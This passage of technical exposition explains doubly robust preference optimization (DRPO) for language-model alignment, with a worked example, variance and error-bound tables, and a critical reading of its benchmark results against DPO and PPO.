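Xu and colleagues use an auxiliary preference model to avoid a wrong reward altogether. Their method, doubly robust preference optimization (DRPO), estimates a policy's total preference, which is its win rate against π_ref. It then looks for the policy that maximizes this estimate minus a KL penalty.

Let w(y) = π(y | X)/π_ref(y | X) be the factor by which policy π makes response y more likely. Let q(y) be the probability, according to the auxiliary model, that a response from π beats y. Each record contributes

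½[q(Y⁽¹⁾) + q(Y⁽²⁾)] + ½[w(Y⁽²⁾) − w(Y⁽¹⁾)](Z − p_η),

and the estimate is the average over all records. As in VRPO, the first part relies on predictions and the second corrects them with real labels. The weights w are new. They are necessary because the labels compare responses from π_ref, while the question is how responses from π would do.

For example, suppose π_ref generates the responses a, b and c of Case 3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and we evaluate the policy that always generates a. Its true win rate is 56%. An uninformative auxiliary model, which assigns every pair a probability of one half, predicts 50%. The policy is 2.5 times as likely as π_ref to generate a, and weighting the correction by 2.5 adds the missing 6 points on average. If we have the right auxiliary model but the wrong π_ref, the correction averages zero and the estimate is again 56%. If the auxiliary model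 is uninformative and we also mistake π_ref for the uniform policy, the weight on a becomes 3 and the estimate is 57.2%. The bias of 1.2 points is the 6-point prediction error multiplied by the 20% error in the weight.

Theorem 2 of Xu and colleagues shows that this product form is general. The mean squared error of the estimate equals the semiparametric efficiency bound, the smallest large-sample variance that a regular estimator can have, plus three terms. Two are each of order 1/n times the error in one of the two auxiliary models. The third is the square of the product of the two errors. If both errors vanish and their product shrinks faster than 1/√n, the estimator reaches the bound. The theorem assumes that w is bounded above and that the auxiliary models are independent of the data.

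In the example, the variances are:

| Method | Variance of the estimated win rate |
|---|---|
| Weighted labels alone, without an auxiliary model | 0.386/n |
| DRPO, auxiliary probabilities of one half | 0.184/n |
| DRPO, exact auxiliary model | 0.145/n |

The last row is the efficiency bound when π_ref is unknown. A developer who knows π_ref could lower the variance further, to 0.120/n, by averaging the predictions over fresh opponents, as VRPO does with fresh pairs.

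For policies, Xu and colleagues compare upper bounds on the suboptimality gap when a Bradley–Terry reward exists and the policy class contains the best policy. Let e_r be the error in the estimated reward and e_π the relative error in the reference policy:

| Method | Bound on the gap, up to constants |
|---|---|
| Two-stage training with PPO | β + √(v/n) + v/n + e_r |
| DPO | e^(−c/β) + √(v/n)/β + e_π |
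| DRPO | β + √(v/n) + v/n + e_r · e_π |

Here v measures the complexity of the policy class and c is a positive constant. DRPO's bound is the least sensitive to small errors, because e_r and e_π enter only as a product. But a smaller upper bound doesn't prove that the actual gap is smaller. Also, DPO's bound has no reward-error term only under the assumption that the policy class contains the best policy, which rules out misspecification of the policy class.

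In Case 1, with an accurate auxiliary model, a small β and an unrestricted policy class, DRPO learns to write the medium-length response, which has the highest total preference against a uniform π_ref, while VRPO still gives all three lengths the same expected score. DRPO avoids the wrong reward because it does not represent the preferences with a reward, but it has to evaluate policies that may be far from π_ref. A policy whose log-probabilities exceed those of π_ref by an average of 0.1 per token gives a 100-token response a weight of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Xu and colleagues clip large weights to stabilise training, which limits the variance but also weakens the correction for a wrong preference model.

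Unlike the VRPO experiments, their experiments test the estimator directly. In 500 simulations on IMDb, they estimated a DPO-trained policy's win rate, whose true value was 68.1%. When either auxiliary model was correct, the mean squared error became small with a moderately large sample. When both were wrong, with random preference probabilities and an incorrect reference policy, the error hardly fell beyond 800 comparisons.

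GPT-4o judged the comparisons between trained policies. On TL;DR, DRPO with a Bradley–Terry auxiliary model had win rates from 57.5% to 98.5% against seven variants of DPO. All seven rates are multiples of 0.5%, which suggests about 200 test prompts and a standard error of up to 3.5 percentage points. On that estimate, the closest result, 57.5% against a variant called ORPO, is only about two standard errors above 50%.

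On prompts from the HH dataset, DRPO with a general preference model did best. The version with a Bradley–Terry auxiliary model beat PPO in 57% of comparisons, although both used the same reward model, and did about as well as DPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the general version had a length-controlled win rate of 86.4% over the supervised model, compared with 92.2% for Dr. DPO, the best of the noise-robust variants of DPO. Xu and colleagues nonetheless describe DRPO as comparable to those variants. They expect an auxiliary model with an explicit term for label noise to do better.
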